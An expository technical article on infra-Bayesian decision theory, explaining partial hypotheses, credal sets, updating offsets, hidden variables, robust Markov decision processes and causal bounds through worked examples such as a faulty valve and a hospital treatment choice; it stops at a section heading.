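The argument that an agent is too small to describe its world exactly does not apply to partial descriptions. "The expected total is 600 trips" is a short statement however complicated the suburb is. Gelb's *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* describes a systematic way to obtain such statements by merging many detailed states of the world into a few coarse ones and staying agnostic about what happens inside them. But a given class may still contain no true partial hypothesis, or only uninformative ones. A designer who fixes the total at 600 when weekends bring 725 has made the same kind of mistake as one who forgets that the room cools at night. Still, a well-chosen class may contain a true partial hypothesis, whereas no class the agent could use would have contained an exact description of the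 world.

Other branches of learning theory also use partial hypotheses. Kosoy and Pathak cite a framework by Pour, Mansouri and Ben-David in which each hypothesis gives every example a set of possible labels instead of a single label. The learner competes with somebody who knows the true hypothesis but not which label in the set will be correct.

### Incomplete models

The idea predates the name infra-Bayesianism. In *Forecasting using incomplete models*, Kosoy (2017) studied a forecaster that watches an endless sequence of observations and takes no actions. An *incomplete model* is a convex set of probability distributions over whole sequences. In one example, bits arrive in pairs, where the first bit can be anything and the second repeats it. Kosoy called this setting "partially realizable" because the environment must satisfy some incomplete model in the forecaster's class. It is also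 "partially unrealizable" because an adversary may choose any distribution that the model allows, even in response to the forecasts.

The main theorem applies to any countable collection of incomplete models, meaning one that could be written out as a list. For any such collection, there is a single forecaster whose forecasts converge, with probability one, to every model in the collection that the environment satisfies. Convergence means that the distance from the forecast to the nearest distribution the model allows, given the observations so far, shrinks to zero. In the example with the pairs, the forecaster's probability of a match in the next pair approaches one, and so does its probability of a match in a pair any fixed number of places ahead. A Bayesian learner that assumes independent coin flips would miss this pattern, just as it missed the alternating one.

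The proof adapts a method called logical induction and uses an imaginary prediction market, in which gamblers bet against the forecaster and the forecasts serve as prices. Each incomplete model has its own gamblers, who profit if the model is true and the forecast violates it. A fixed-point theorem ensures that the forecaster can always set prices at which the gamblers as a group make no net profit, which keeps each gambler's winnings bounded. If the forecasts kept straying from a true model, that model's gamblers would win without limit, so the forecasts must approach the model.

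Another of Kosoy's examples shows how little an incomplete model needs to cover. The model requires only that each of three possible readings always have a probability of at least 0.1. This is true of any process observed through a sensor that outputs a uniformly random reading 30 percent of the time. The model describes a property of the sensor and leaves the process behind it open.

The theorem gives no rate of convergence, and Kosoy sets aside how much computation the forecasts require. The convergence is also weaker than that of a Bayesian learner with an exact hypothesis, since that learner's forecasts eventually become reliable over arbitrarily long periods. The forecaster only observes, so the theorem does not cover how an agent should act. Diffractor and Vanessa try to address this in the 2020 sequence.

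### Mixtures and unions

An agent with several partial hypotheses can combine them in two ways, both of which Aryal and colleagues implemented in a program. In a *classical mixture*, the agent gives each hypothesis a probability. The combined set contains every average of one distribution from each hypothesis, weighted by those probabilities. In a *Knightian union*, the agent pools the distributions from all the hypotheses without weights.

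Take the two earlier hypotheses about the second urn, that red has a probability between 0.4 and 0.6 and that it has one between 0.7 and 0.9. With equal weights, the mixture allows any probability from 0.55 to 0.75, while the union allows everything in either of the original ranges. A bet that pays 100 dollars on red then has these lower expectations:

mixture: 0.5 × 40 + 0.5 × 70 = 55

union: the smaller of 40 and 70 = 40

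At a price of 45 dollars, an agent with the mixture buys the bet and an agent with the union declines it. The union isn't convex, because it has a gap between 0.6 and 0.7, but filling the gap wouldn't change the agent's decisions. As Kosoy's thesis explains, adding the missing mixtures and boundary points to a set never changes its lowest expected value, so the theory can require credal sets to be closed and convex without losing generality.

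How an agent combines its hypotheses matters most when one of them is vacuous. Suppose the agent must choose a colour for a free bet, and it combines the vacuous hypothesis with one that gives red a probability between 0.7 and 0.9. Under the union, both bets are worth nothing in the worst case, so the agent has no reason to prefer red. In a mixture that gives the vacuous hypothesis a weight of 0.1, the bet on red is worth 63 dollars and the bet on black 9. The vacuous hypothesis adds zero to both values, so it doesn't affect which bet is better. An infra-Bayesian agent can therefore put an ordinary prior over its hypotheses and take the worst case only within each one.

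### Why updating needs an offset

Credal sets are no longer enough once an agent makes a plan, observes something and then has to decide whether to stick to it. Diffractor and Vanessa show this with two environments. In both, the agent sees the result of a fair coin toss and then says "heads" or "tails". In COPY, it receives 1 for naming the side that came up and 0 otherwise. In REVERSE HEADS, after heads it receives 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads", and after tails it receives 0.5 whatever it says. The agent has Knightian uncertainty about which environment it is in.

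After tails, the agent should say "tails", which helps in COPY and does no harm in REVERSE HEADS. The table shows the expected reward of the two remaining plans, calculated before the toss.

| What the agent plans to say after heads | COPY | REVERSE HEADS | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Heads" | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| "Tails" | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |

The agent therefore plans to say "tails". If the coin lands heads and the agent then considers only the rewards that are still possible, each answer earns 1 in one environment and 0 in the other, so it no longer has a reason to follow its plan. It would abandon the plan outright if saying "heads" after heads earned 0.1 in REVERSE HEADS instead of 0. Before the toss, the plan to say "tails" would still have the better worst case, 0.5 against 0.3, but after heads the worst cases would be 0.1 for "heads" and 0 for "tails".

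Infra-Bayesianism solves this by attaching two numbers to each probability distribution μ, a scale λ and an offset *b*. The value of a reward function *f* is then

λ × E<sub>μ</sub>[*f*] + *b*

and the lower expectation is the smallest such value in the set. When the agent observes an event, it keeps only the part of λμ that agrees with the observation. It then adds to *b* the expected reward from the branches that the observation has ruled out:

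new offset = *b* + λ × E<sub>μ</sub>[reward on the branches ruled out]

In the example, heads had a probability of one half in both environments, so the scale becomes 0.5 in each. The offset is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 in COPY and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS. Saying "heads" is now worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 = 1 in COPY and 0.5 × 0 + 0.25 = 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS. Saying "tails" is worth 0.5 and 0.75. These values match the table, so the agent says "tails", as it planned. A final step rescales all the values without changing their order.

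The scale weights each distribution by the probability it gave the observation, as Bayes' rule does. A distribution that gave the observation a probability of 0.5 keeps fifty times the scale of one that gave it 0.01. If the set contains only one distribution, the offset adds the same amount to every option, and the procedure reduces to ordinary Bayesian updating.

The offset also has drawbacks. To calculate it, the agent has to know its reward function and what it would have done on the branches that did not happen, whereas a Bayesian can update without knowing either. The updated set is also generally no longer a credal set, so one cannot simply check whether it contains the true distribution. The consistency relation applies to the agent's initial hypothesis. Appel and Kosoy's hypotheses need no offsets, because they impose the same credal sets on every round, whatever happened before.

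## Missing variables

A partial hypothesis can be true of a world that contains a variable nobody has thought of. The proof takes only a few lines.

### Why convexity covers hidden variables

Let *z* be a variable that affects outcomes but that the agent never observes, such as the temperature of the room around the water tank. Let *P*<sub>*a*,*z*</sub> be the distribution of outcomes when the agent takes action *a* while the variable has the value *z*, and suppose that *M*(*a*) contains *P*<sub>*a*,*z*</sub> for every action and every value. Some process sets the variable on each round. It may be random or follow a schedule, and it may react to everything that has happened so far, including the agent's own actions. Whatever the process is, after a history *h* and an action *a* each value *z* has some probability *w*(*z*), so the next outcome has the distribution

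θ(*h*)(*a*) = Σ<sub>*z*</sub> *w*(*z*) × *P*<sub>*a*,*z*</sub>

The weights are never negative and sum to one, so this is a mixture of distributions in *M*(*a*). Because *M*(*a*) is convex, it contains the mixture too. The argument works for every history and every action, so θ ⊨ *M*, and *M* is a true hypothesis. (If *z* varies continuously, the sum becomes an integral. The average still lies in *M*(*a*), because credal sets are closed.)

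*M* is defined only in terms of actions and outcomes, so the agent doesn't have to name the hidden variable, know how many values it has or predict how it changes. Several hidden variables are no harder to handle than one, because together they form a single variable whose values are combinations of theirs. A precise model, by contrast, needs the correct weights, which may change after every observation.

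The proof assumes that the action and the current value of *z* together determine the distribution of the outcome. If wear from past use also affects the outcome, then the wear is part of *z*, and *M*(*a*) has to cover its effects.

The engineer's range for the tank, a cooling rate between 0.3 and 0.6 degrees a minute, works because it contains the daytime and night-time rates and therefore every mixture of them. It would still hold if day and night came at irregular intervals.

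### A hidden valve

A machine has two modes, A and B, and each attempt either succeeds or fails. The probability of success depends on an internal valve that the model omits.

| Valve | Success with A | Success with B |
|---|---|---|
| Open | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Shut | 0.5 | 0.6 |

While the engineers collected their data, the valve happened to be shut 10 percent of the time. A precise model that fits these data gives the two modes the following probabilities of success:

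A: 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.86

B: 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.69

An agent with this model picks A. Under the partial hypothesis, A succeeds with a probability between 0.5 and 0.9, and B with a probability between 0.6 and 0.7. An agent that applies the maximin rule to this hypothesis picks B, because B's success probability is at least 0.6. As long as the valve is shut 10 percent of the time, B yields on average 0.17 fewer successes per round than A.

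| Share of rounds with the valve shut | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| 10% | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| 50% | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| 90% | 0.54 | 0.61 |
| 100% | 0.50 | 0.60 |

B is the better choice only if the valve is shut more than two thirds of the time. Even then, its advantage is at most 0.1, while A's can reach 0.2. An agent minimizing its largest possible shortfall against the better mode would therefore choose A. The maximin agent chooses B because its minimum is higher, 0.6 instead of 0.5. Whether that is worth the potential loss, which researchers have also measured in larger problems, depends on how much harm failures do.

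The partial hypothesis also remains correct when the valve reacts to the agent. Suppose the valve shuts after every use of A and opens after every use of B. An operator who alternates between the modes always uses A with the valve open and B with the valve shut, so the records show success rates of 90 percent for A and 60 percent for B. A precise model based on these records recommends A on every round. But using A every round keeps the valve shut from the second round on, and A then succeeds only half the time. An agent that always uses B keeps the valve open and succeeds 70 percent of the time. This problem is related to that of hidden common causes, in which an unseen factor influences both the choice of an action and its result.

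A precise learner that kept counting would notice A's poor results and eventually switch, but more data does not always help. In *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, Kosoy told the podcast host Daniel Filan that if part of the world behaves in a way that no hypothesis covers, a Bayesian learner can also fail to learn the parts that are perfectly regular.

To see how, take a sequence of bits in which each even-numbered bit is 1 with probability 0.6. Something outside the model drives the odd-numbered bits, and 90 percent of them are 1. The learner has two hypotheses:

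| | Even-numbered bits are 1 | Odd-numbered bits are 1 |
|---|---|---|
| First hypothesis | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Second hypothesis | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Truth | 0.6 | 0.9 |

The first hypothesis is right about the even-numbered bits, but the odd-numbered bits count heavily against it because 0.7 is closer to 0.9 than 0.5 is. After 20 pairs of bits, a learner that started with equal probabilities will typically favour the second hypothesis by about 100 to 1, so its predictions for the even-numbered bits will be wrong. A partial hypothesis can state the probability for the even-numbered bits and leave the others open. The odd-numbered bits then provide no evidence for or against it.

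### Somebody has to know the width

Now suppose the valve can also jam halfway, where A succeeds with probability 0.5 and B with probability 0.2. The partial hypothesis is then false, because its credal set for B contains no success probability below 0.6. An agent that relies on it keeps choosing B. If the valve jams for good, the agent succeeds on 20% of its attempts instead of the 60% or more it expected, and it would have done better with A.

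A hypothesis that allowed for the jam would give B a range from 0.2 to 0.7. The agent would then pick A, which guarantees 0.5. So the agent can leave the valve out of its model, but its credal sets must include the valve's largest effect. A mistake about that effect can reverse the decision.

Past rounds cannot show the largest effect if the valve has never been in the position that causes it. One could estimate how often jams occur by assuming a constant rate, but partial hypotheses are meant to avoid such assumptions.

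Sometimes a bound is easier to justify than a model. By the tank's formula, water at 60 degrees cools by 0.6 degrees a minute in a room at 0 degrees and by 0.3 degrees a minute in a room at 30 degrees. The engineer's range is therefore right as long as the room stays between 0 and 30 degrees. To justify it, she needs to know how cold or warm the room can get, but she doesn't need to list everything that could change its temperature, such as an open window or a broken radiator. Nobody has such a limit for the valve until somebody opens the machine. A designer who allowed for every conceivable valve position would have to let both probabilities range from 0 to 1, which is the vacuous hypothesis.

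### A valve that never moves

The proof allows the valve to move on every round. If the valve is stuck, the hypothesis is still true, because it also allows the valve to stay in place. But the agent then guards against movements that never happen.

In the choice between A and B, this doesn't change the guarantee. If the valve is stuck shut, no strategy beats B, so 0.6 remains the highest success rate that any strategy can guarantee. But the agent does miss an opportunity. Suppose it will make 10,000 attempts and uses A for the first 100. It can expect about 90 successes if the valve is open and 50 if it is shut, which is enough to tell the two apart. If the valve is shut, the agent loses about 10 successes by trying A. If it is open, the agent can keep using A and get about 2,000 more successes in total than by always using B.

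The guarantee itself suffers when one valve affects several steps of a plan. Suppose a job has two stages, and both must succeed.

| Valve | First stage succeeds | Second stage succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Open | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Shut | 0.5 | 0.9 |

If the valve stays in one position throughout, the job succeeds with probability 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, whichever position that is. If the position can change between stages, the worst case is that the valve is shut for the first stage and open for the second, and the probability falls to 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. An agent that plans for this worst case would reject the job for one whose probability of success is always 0.35.

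Researchers know this problem from *robust Markov decision processes*. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of states, actions and rewards, together with the probability of moving from each state to each other state under each action. The robust version replaces these probabilities with a set of candidates, from which nature picks the worst. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, calls such a set *s-rectangular* if it is a Cartesian product over the states:

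𝒫 = 𝒫<sub>1</sub> × 𝒫<sub>2</sub> × … × 𝒫<sub>*n*</sub>

Here 𝒫<sub>*i*</sub> contains the candidates for the transitions out of state *i*. In a product, nature can combine any candidate for one state with any candidate for another. Under a simple check from Grand-Clément, no parameter may appear in the transitions out of two different states. The two-stage job fails this check because the valve's position affects both stages. Making the set rectangular requires adding the impossible combination in which the valve is shut for the first stage and open for the second. The robustness guarantee for the larger set is sound because that set still contains the real possibilities, but it is lower than it needs to be.

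*Robust decision-making under risk and ambiguity* (2021) describes rectangularity as a form of independence assumption. People make this assumption mainly because it keeps the calculation manageable. Under s-rectangularity, the best guaranteed value *v*(*s*) of being in state *s* satisfies

*v*(*s*) = max over π of min over *P* in 𝒫<sub>*s*</sub> of E<sub>π,*P*</sub>[*r* + γ*v*(*s*′)]

where π is the agent's rule for choosing an action in that state, *r* is the immediate reward, *s*′ is the next state and γ is a discount factor below one that makes later rewards count for less. Each minimum involves only one state, so a computer can start from a guess for *v* and apply the equation over and over. Each pass shrinks the largest error by at least the factor γ. If a parameter links two states, nature's choice in one restricts its choice in the other, and this method no longer gives the right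 answer.

*Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Badings and colleagues, 2024) reports that for convex rectangular sets, computing the guaranteed value of a given strategy takes polynomial time, and some best strategy depends only on the current state. Without rectangularity, the same computation is NP-hard, so an efficient general method is unlikely to exist, and the best strategy may have to depend on the past and randomize.

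Suilen and colleagues also discuss a stricter condition, *(s, a)-rectangularity*, which makes nature's options independent across actions as well as across states. Garud Iyengar showed that under this condition the guaranteed value is the same whether or not nature has to repeat its choice each time the agent returns to a state, at least if both sides use strategies that depend only on the current state. That fits the choice between A and B, where the guarantee was 0.6 whether the valve was stuck or moving. In the two-stage job, breaking the link between different states lowered the guarantee.

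The credal sets in Appel and Kosoy's hypotheses have this stricter form because each action has its own set. The valve can therefore be open if the agent picks one mode and shut if it picks the other. This does no harm for A and B, since a shut valve is the worst case for both. In an example by Suilen and colleagues, two actions share a parameter that helps one and hurts the other. Nature can hold the agent to an expected reward of 75 if it must fix the parameter before seeing the action, and to 55 if it can respond to the action.

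An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can avoid the problem by describing entire courses of events instead of single rounds. *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, a post by Kosoy and Appel, uses hypotheses that amount to a closed convex set of environments, each of which specifies what happens after every history. For the stuck valve, the set contains an environment in which the valve is always open, one in which it is always shut, and mixtures of the two, in which chance sets the valve once, at the start. The two-stage job succeeds with probability 0.45 in every one of these environments, so the agent takes it.

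Kosoy's incomplete models from 2017 already had this form. No fixed credal set for a single bit can express the rule that the second bit of each pair repeats the first, because the rule links bits at different times. Appel and Kosoy's framework can capture some such links if each round is a whole episode, because the designer can then require the valve to stay in the same position until the episode ends.

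If the valve might be stuck, another, simpler remedy is to put three hypotheses in the class: one in which the valve is always open, one in which it is always shut, and the original one, in which it moves. An agent with low regret against all three earns nearly 0.9 per round if the valve is stuck open, and nearly 0.6 or more in the other cases.

Whole-history hypotheses lose the computational advantage of rectangularity. Suilen and colleagues describe a special case, the *multi-environment Markov decision process*, in which nature picks one environment from a finite list at the start and never changes it. The agent has to infer the environment from what happens, so the best strategy generally depends on the past. With two environments, an algorithm can decide in polynomial time whether some strategy reaches a goal with probability one. When the number of environments is unrestricted, the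 question is PSPACE-complete, which probably makes it harder than any problem in NP. An agent that updates such a hypothesis also needs the offsets from the example with COPY and REVERSE HEADS.

Some models lie between the two extremes. *Imprecise Probabilities Meet Partial Observability* (2024) uses the term *stickiness* for the extent to which nature's earlier choices bind it later. With full stickiness nature chooses once, and with zero stickiness it chooses afresh at every step. *Robust Markov Decision Process* (2018) builds all the transition probabilities from a small number of shared factors, so that a change in one factor affects many states together. It recommends this for the many applications where the probabilities have common causes, such as a single valve that affects a whole plan. Unlike the original proof, both approaches require the designer to know something about how the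 hidden variable behaves.

### Variables that only affect what people value

All of these variables eventually show up in the recorded outcomes. Now suppose that whenever the valve is shut, mode B also sends waste water into a neighbour's well. Each discharge does as much harm as five failures, but the machine records only success and failure. The agent still picks B when the valve is shut, although an attempt with B is then worth 0.6 − 5 = −4.4 and one with A is worth 0.5.

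No choice of credal sets can correct this. Appel and Kosoy assume that reward is a known function *r*(*a*, *o*) of the action and the observed outcome. A second machine, identical except that no pipe leads to the well, would produce the same distribution of successes and failures after every history, so exactly the same hypotheses are true of both machines. The agent behaves identically with both and has the same regret, but with the first machine the neighbour's water is undrinkable. Even the vacuous hypothesis doesn't help, because it makes both modes worth zero in the worst case and so gives the agent no reason to prefer A.

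A designer who knows about the well can change the reward function, cautiously giving each combination of action and outcome the lowest value that any state of the well would allow. A success with B then counts as −4 and a failure as −5, so the agent picks A. But this requires the designer to think of the well and assign a value to the damage. The convexity argument removes that requirement only for variables that affect the recorded outcomes.

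Kosoy regards this as a flaw in the usual way of modelling agents. Kosoy told Filan that people care about someone's suffering even when they don't see it, whereas the usual framework attaches rewards only to what the agent observes. Kosoy and Appel developed *infra-Bayesian physicalism* as a replacement. In it, the agent's *loss*, the quantity it tries to keep low, depends on facts about the world, specifically on which computations the universe runs and on their results.

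"Computation" here includes a person's thoughts and the behaviour of groundwater under a given theory of physics, since both correspond to programs. To make the agent care about the well, a designer would write a groundwater simulation and define "polluted" within it. *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* outlines this method for an agent that wants as many diamonds as possible. The theory of physics can be incomplete, since Knightian uncertainty can represent whatever it leaves open.

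The agent also needs a way to tell which computations the universe runs. Each of its hypotheses is a joint belief about the state of the physical world and the outputs of programs. The *bridge transform* turns this into a belief about which programs are running. Roughly, it compares what the physical world would look like if a program's output were 0 with what it would look like if the output were 1. If somebody has typed 7 × 9 into a working calculator, the display depends on the answer, so the universe is running that multiplication. If the world would look the same whatever the answer was, there is no evidence that the universe runs it. The agent locates itself the same way, by looking for where events depend on the output of its own code.

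With such a loss function, a designer can state that the well matters even if no sensor monitors it. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, a later post, lists unobserved rewards among the problems that the theory solves automatically. That claim is too strong, because an agent may be able to represent a goal but unable to find out the facts it depends on. If two hypotheses agree about everything the agent will ever observe but disagree about the well, experience cannot favour either one. The agent's choice then depends on its prior and on the worst case within each hypothesis.

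The definition of value also has odd consequences. Kosoy accepts that a detailed simulation of a thing is as good as the thing itself to a physicalist agent. In the construction for diamonds, the agent also counts only the best history that the universe runs. By the same rule, an agent could pollute the real well and run a detailed simulation of a clean one, and its loss would be no greater than if it had left the well alone.

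The original theory also includes a *monotonicity principle*, under which running more computations can never increase the loss. For an agent that cares only about the experience of a red room and the experience of a green one, having neither must be the worst case and having both must be the best. More generally, no outcome can be worse than the destruction of everything the agent cares about, although people can easily imagine worlds they would consider worse than that. The principle follows from the way the bridge transform treats ignorance. Any description of the world might leave out finer detail, and that detail might contain further computations, so the agent can never be certain that a program is not running. If it wanted to prevent a program from running, the worst case would be that the program runs anyway, whatever the agent did.

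*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* removes this restriction with a new bridge transform, which starts from the possibilities in which as few computations as possible are running. An agent can then believe that a program is not running and prefer to keep it that way. Unlike the old transform, the new one can add possibilities about computations when a belief about the world becomes more specific. If the agent starts out knowing nothing about physics or computations, the new transform makes it confident that the two are entirely unconnected.

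Neither version has a regret bound, and the later post calls the lack of a connection to learning theory the biggest gap in the theory. Kosoy has sketched a possible first result. If the agent can run an experiment that reveals which universe it is in, with almost no loss of utility, it should do about as well as if it had known from the start. Even this simple case excludes the neighbour's well, because no experiment available to the machine reveals whether the water is clean.

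## Wrong causal structure

A partial hypothesis contains no causal arrows, so a designer cannot draw one backwards. It only limits what may follow from the agent's own actions. For the tank, one limit might be that if the agent warms the thermometer by hand, the water will be no warmer a minute later. This limit holds whatever the designer believes about the arrow between water and thermometer.

In causal inference, *P*(*y* | do(*a*)) is the probability of an outcome *y* when somebody sets the action to *a*, while *P*(*y* | *a*) is the probability of *y* among the cases where the action happened to be *a*. A partial hypothesis limits the first quantity, but its designer may have data only about the second. If the designer uses that data to set the limits, the hypothesis can contain causal errors even though it has no causal graph.

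### Records of other people's decisions

A hospital wants an agent to decide whether patients receive a treatment. Half of the patients have severe cases and half have mild ones. Doctors judge severity at the bedside and treat mostly the severe cases, but the hospital's records don't include severity.

| | Share that doctors treat | Recovery if treated | Recovery if untreated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 90% | 0.5 | 0.3 |
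| Mild | 10% | 0.9 | 0.8 |

Nine tenths of the treated patients are severe cases, and nine tenths of the untreated ones are mild. The recovery rates in the records are therefore

treated: 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.54

untreated: 0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.75

If the agent treated everyone, or no one, half of the patients in either case would be severe:

treat everyone: 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.70

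treat no one: 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.55

The treatment helps both groups, but it seems harmful in the records because severity is a *confounder*, a common cause of the action and the outcome.

Suppose the designer has 10,000 records, half of them of treated patients, and builds a partial hypothesis from the two recorded recovery rates plus or minus two standard errors. The intervals run from 0.53 to 0.55 with treatment and from 0.74 to 0.76 without. Both exclude the true rates, and more records would only narrow them. An agent that trusts this hypothesis treats no one, so about 5,500 of the next 10,000 patients recover instead of 7,000.

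If the records had included severity, the designer could have calculated 0.70 and 0.55 directly by weighting the rates for severe and mild cases equally. Causal researchers call an effect *identifiable* if the available data and assumptions determine it, which they don't here.

### Bounds without causal assumptions

The designer can instead ask what the records imply if doctors may have chosen their patients in any way at all. *Bounding Causal Effects and Counterfactuals* (2025) derives the answer by splitting the patients into those whom doctors treated and those whom they didn't. If everyone received the treatment, the recovery rate would be

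0.5 × 0.54 + 0.5 × *u*

where *u* is the rate at which the untreated patients would have recovered with treatment. Nobody observed *u*, but it lies between 0 and 1, so the recovery rate lies between 0.27 and 0.77. The same calculation without treatment gives 0.375 to 0.875. Both intervals contain the truth. *Nonparametric Bounds and Sensitivity Analysis of Treatment Effects* (2015) credits these bounds to Robins and Manski, who found them independently, and notes that nobody can narrow them without further assumptions.

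It also notes that the bounds never show whether a treatment helps. In the hospital, the effect of treating everyone instead of no one could be anything from −0.605 to 0.395. The maximin rule still selects treating no one, because the worst case is 0.375 for treating no one and 0.27 for treating everyone. This is the same mistake as before, even though the hypothesis is now true.

The lower bound for an action is the share of all patients who both received it and recovered. If doctors give a treatment to a tenth of their patients, its lower bound cannot exceed 0.1, even if it cures every one of them. A maximin agent with these bounds therefore favours actions that people have already taken often.

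Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye (2023), in *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification*, prove a related result about a policy maker who must either adopt a new policy or keep the status quo. The data are noisy, and even an unlimited amount might not reveal the better option. If the worst case for the status quo is one in which the new policy would be no better, the maximin rule, which the paper calls "ultra-pessimistic", allows the policy maker to ignore the data and keep the status quo. When both options are unknown and could be arbitrarily bad, typically every way of deciding satisfies the rule, so the rule gives no guidance.

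They prefer instead to minimize the largest possible shortfall against the better option. In the hospital, treating no one risks a shortfall of 0.395 and treating everyone risks 0.605. Under a formula they cite from Manski, the best compromise is to treat a randomly chosen 39.5 percent of patients. This limits the expected shortfall to 0.24 and also creates a randomized trial.

Another option is to add knowledge. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) gives the example of assuming that the treatment harms nobody. The untreated patients who recovered, 37.5 percent of all patients, would then also have recovered with treatment, which raises the lower bound on the recovery rate under treatment from 0.27 to 0.645. The table compares the resulting hypothesis with the others, including one whose designer knows only the recovery rates of severe and mild cases.

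| Source of the hypothesis | Recovery if treated | Recovery if untreated | Maximin choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded rates, two standard errors | 0.53 to 0.55 | 0.74 to 0.76 | No treatment |
| Records, no causal assumptions | 0.27 to 0.77 | 0.375 to 0.875 | No treatment |
| Records, treatment harms nobody | 0.645 to 0.77 | 0.375 to 0.645 | Treatment |
| Known rates for severe and mild cases | 0.5 to 0.9 | 0.3 to 0.8 | Treatment |
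| Truth | 0.70 | 0.55 | Treatment |

Only the first hypothesis is false. The third almost settles the decision by assumption, because under it the treatment harms nobody and so is never the worse choice. The fourth is true by the earlier result about hidden variables, since its credal sets contain the rates for both kinds of patient.

The fourth hypothesis also remains true if an epidemic raises the share of severe cases above 85 percent. The second becomes false, because fewer than 37.5 percent of untreated patients then recover. The "assumption-free" bounds do assume that future patients resemble past ones. A designer who expects such changes has to widen the bounds or calculate them separately for different kinds of patients. *Optimizing Patient Placement in Normal Care Units* (2026) does the latter, using the patient characteristics in a hospital's records.

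### What the agent's own trials add

An infra-Bayesian learner chooses the treatment itself, so it doesn't have to rely on the hospital's records. If it has no information about severity when it chooses, half of the patients it treats are severe cases. About 70 of the first 100 recover, compared with the 54 expected from the recorded rate, a difference of about three standard errors. Even an agent that treats no one soon finds that something is wrong, because about 55 of its first 100 patients recover instead of the expected 75.

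Whether the agent ever tries the treatment depends on its hypothesis class. If the class contains only the assumption-free bounds, the maximin value is 0.375. Treating no one yields 0.55, so the agent has no regret to reduce and no reason to experiment. If the class also contains a second true hypothesis, that between 65 and 75 percent of treated patients recover, the agent must treat most patients to reach that hypothesis's maximin value of 0.65. The designer doesn't need to know in advance that this hypothesis is true, because the class can contain a series of such ranges.

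The agent's own data can be confounded too. Suppose it sees a nurse's notes and treats the patients who look worst. If it then compares recovery rates without adjusting for the notes, it repeats the hospital's mistake. One remedy is to define the action as a whole rule, such as "treat everyone with a fever", and to choose among rules before seeing the patient. If doctors sometimes override the agent, the action is "recommend treatment", and the credal set for that action has to cover whatever the doctors do next.

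Sometimes there are no trials, because a failure might be too harmful, the decision might arise only once, or a verifier might have to judge a plan in advance. The records can still rule out some world models. *Causal Falsification of Digital Twins* (2023) uses Manski's bounds to test simulators of real processes, since the bounds hold however strong the unmeasured confounding is. A simulator that predicts 80 percent recovery with treatment must be wrong, because that rate lies outside the bounds. A simulator that predicts 54 percent is also wrong, but it passes the test because its prediction lies within the bounds.

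This test has almost no power for plans with many steps. A recorded case provides information about a plan only if people followed the whole plan. For every other case, the bounds must allow for anything from the worst to the best conceivable outcome. If a plan has ten steps with two options each, and people chose each option half the time, about one case in a thousand matches the plan. The bounds then cover 99.9 percent of the possible range.

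### Three symptoms and a hidden infection

A designer can also use causal knowledge about part of a system and leave the rest open. Kosoy gives an example with a patient who may have any of three symptoms, A, B and C. Every month a doctor sets the doses of several medicines, written together as *x*. The probability of symptom A is

*f*(*x*) + θ × *g*(*x*)

where studies have established the functions *f* and *g*, and θ is an unknown number between 0 and 1 that differs between patients. Symptom C has four formulas of this kind, one for each combination of A and B being present or absent. Symptom B depends on the patient's history in ways that nobody understands, so the hypothesis doesn't limit it at all. A hypothesis therefore consists of five numbers, and its credal sets contain every distribution of symptoms that agrees with them. The doctor looks for the doses with the best guaranteed result,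 whatever B does.

These sets are convex because a fixed conditional probability is a linear condition. If C has probability *c* when B is present, then

*P*(B and C) = *c* × *P*(B)

and any mixture of two distributions that satisfy this equation satisfies it too.

The example assumes that whatever causes B has no influence on C beyond what the presence of B already reveals. Suppose an infection causes both B and C. Among patients without symptom A who receive the same fixed doses, B has a probability of 0.9 and C of 0.8 with the infection, and 0.2 and 0.1 without it. The infection is present in 10 percent of these patients in summer and 50 percent in winter.

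| | Summer | Winter |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of C when B is present | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Probability of C when B is absent | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| Probability of C overall | 0.17 | 0.45 |

Each of Kosoy's hypotheses fixes a single probability *c* of C for patients with symptom B, so none is true in both seasons. Among these patients, the probability of C is 0.8 with the infection and 0.1 without it. The convexity argument doesn't help here, because the credal set would have to contain the distributions both with and without the infection, and no single value of *c* fits both.

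A single value of *c* could be correct for these doses if the infection always had the same probability, whatever had happened before. An infection that lasts for several months breaks this condition, even if its long-run frequency never changes, because last month's symptoms help predict whether it is present this month.

The designer can widen the hypothesis in several ways. The next table gives the highest probability of C that each version allows, the value a cautious doctor has to plan for.

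| What the hypothesis states about C | Highest probability of C | True in both seasons? |
|---|---|---|
| Summer values for C with and without B | 0.33 | No |
| A range from the summer to the winter value in each case | 0.67 | Yes |
| 0.8 with the infection and 0.1 without, after a test for it | 0.80 | Yes |
| Nothing | 1 | Yes |

A doctor who trusts the first version expects C in at most 33 percent of cases, but in winter it occurs in 45 percent. The second version replaces the equation with two inequalities,

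0.33 × *P*(B) ≤ *P*(B and C) ≤ 0.67 × *P*(B)

and does the same for patients without B. It is true as long as the probability of an infection, given everything that has happened so far, stays between 10 and 50 percent. Without that limit, the range for C would be 0.1 to 0.8.

The drawback of the ranges is that Kosoy's main regret bound applies only to credal sets defined by equations, and hypotheses that place an inequality on the expected reward often have poor bounds. The third version uses only equations. It adds the test result to the outcome, leaves the frequency of infection to nature, and fixes only how the infection affects C. However, it requires someone to suspect the infection and have a test for it.

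### Causal models as credal networks

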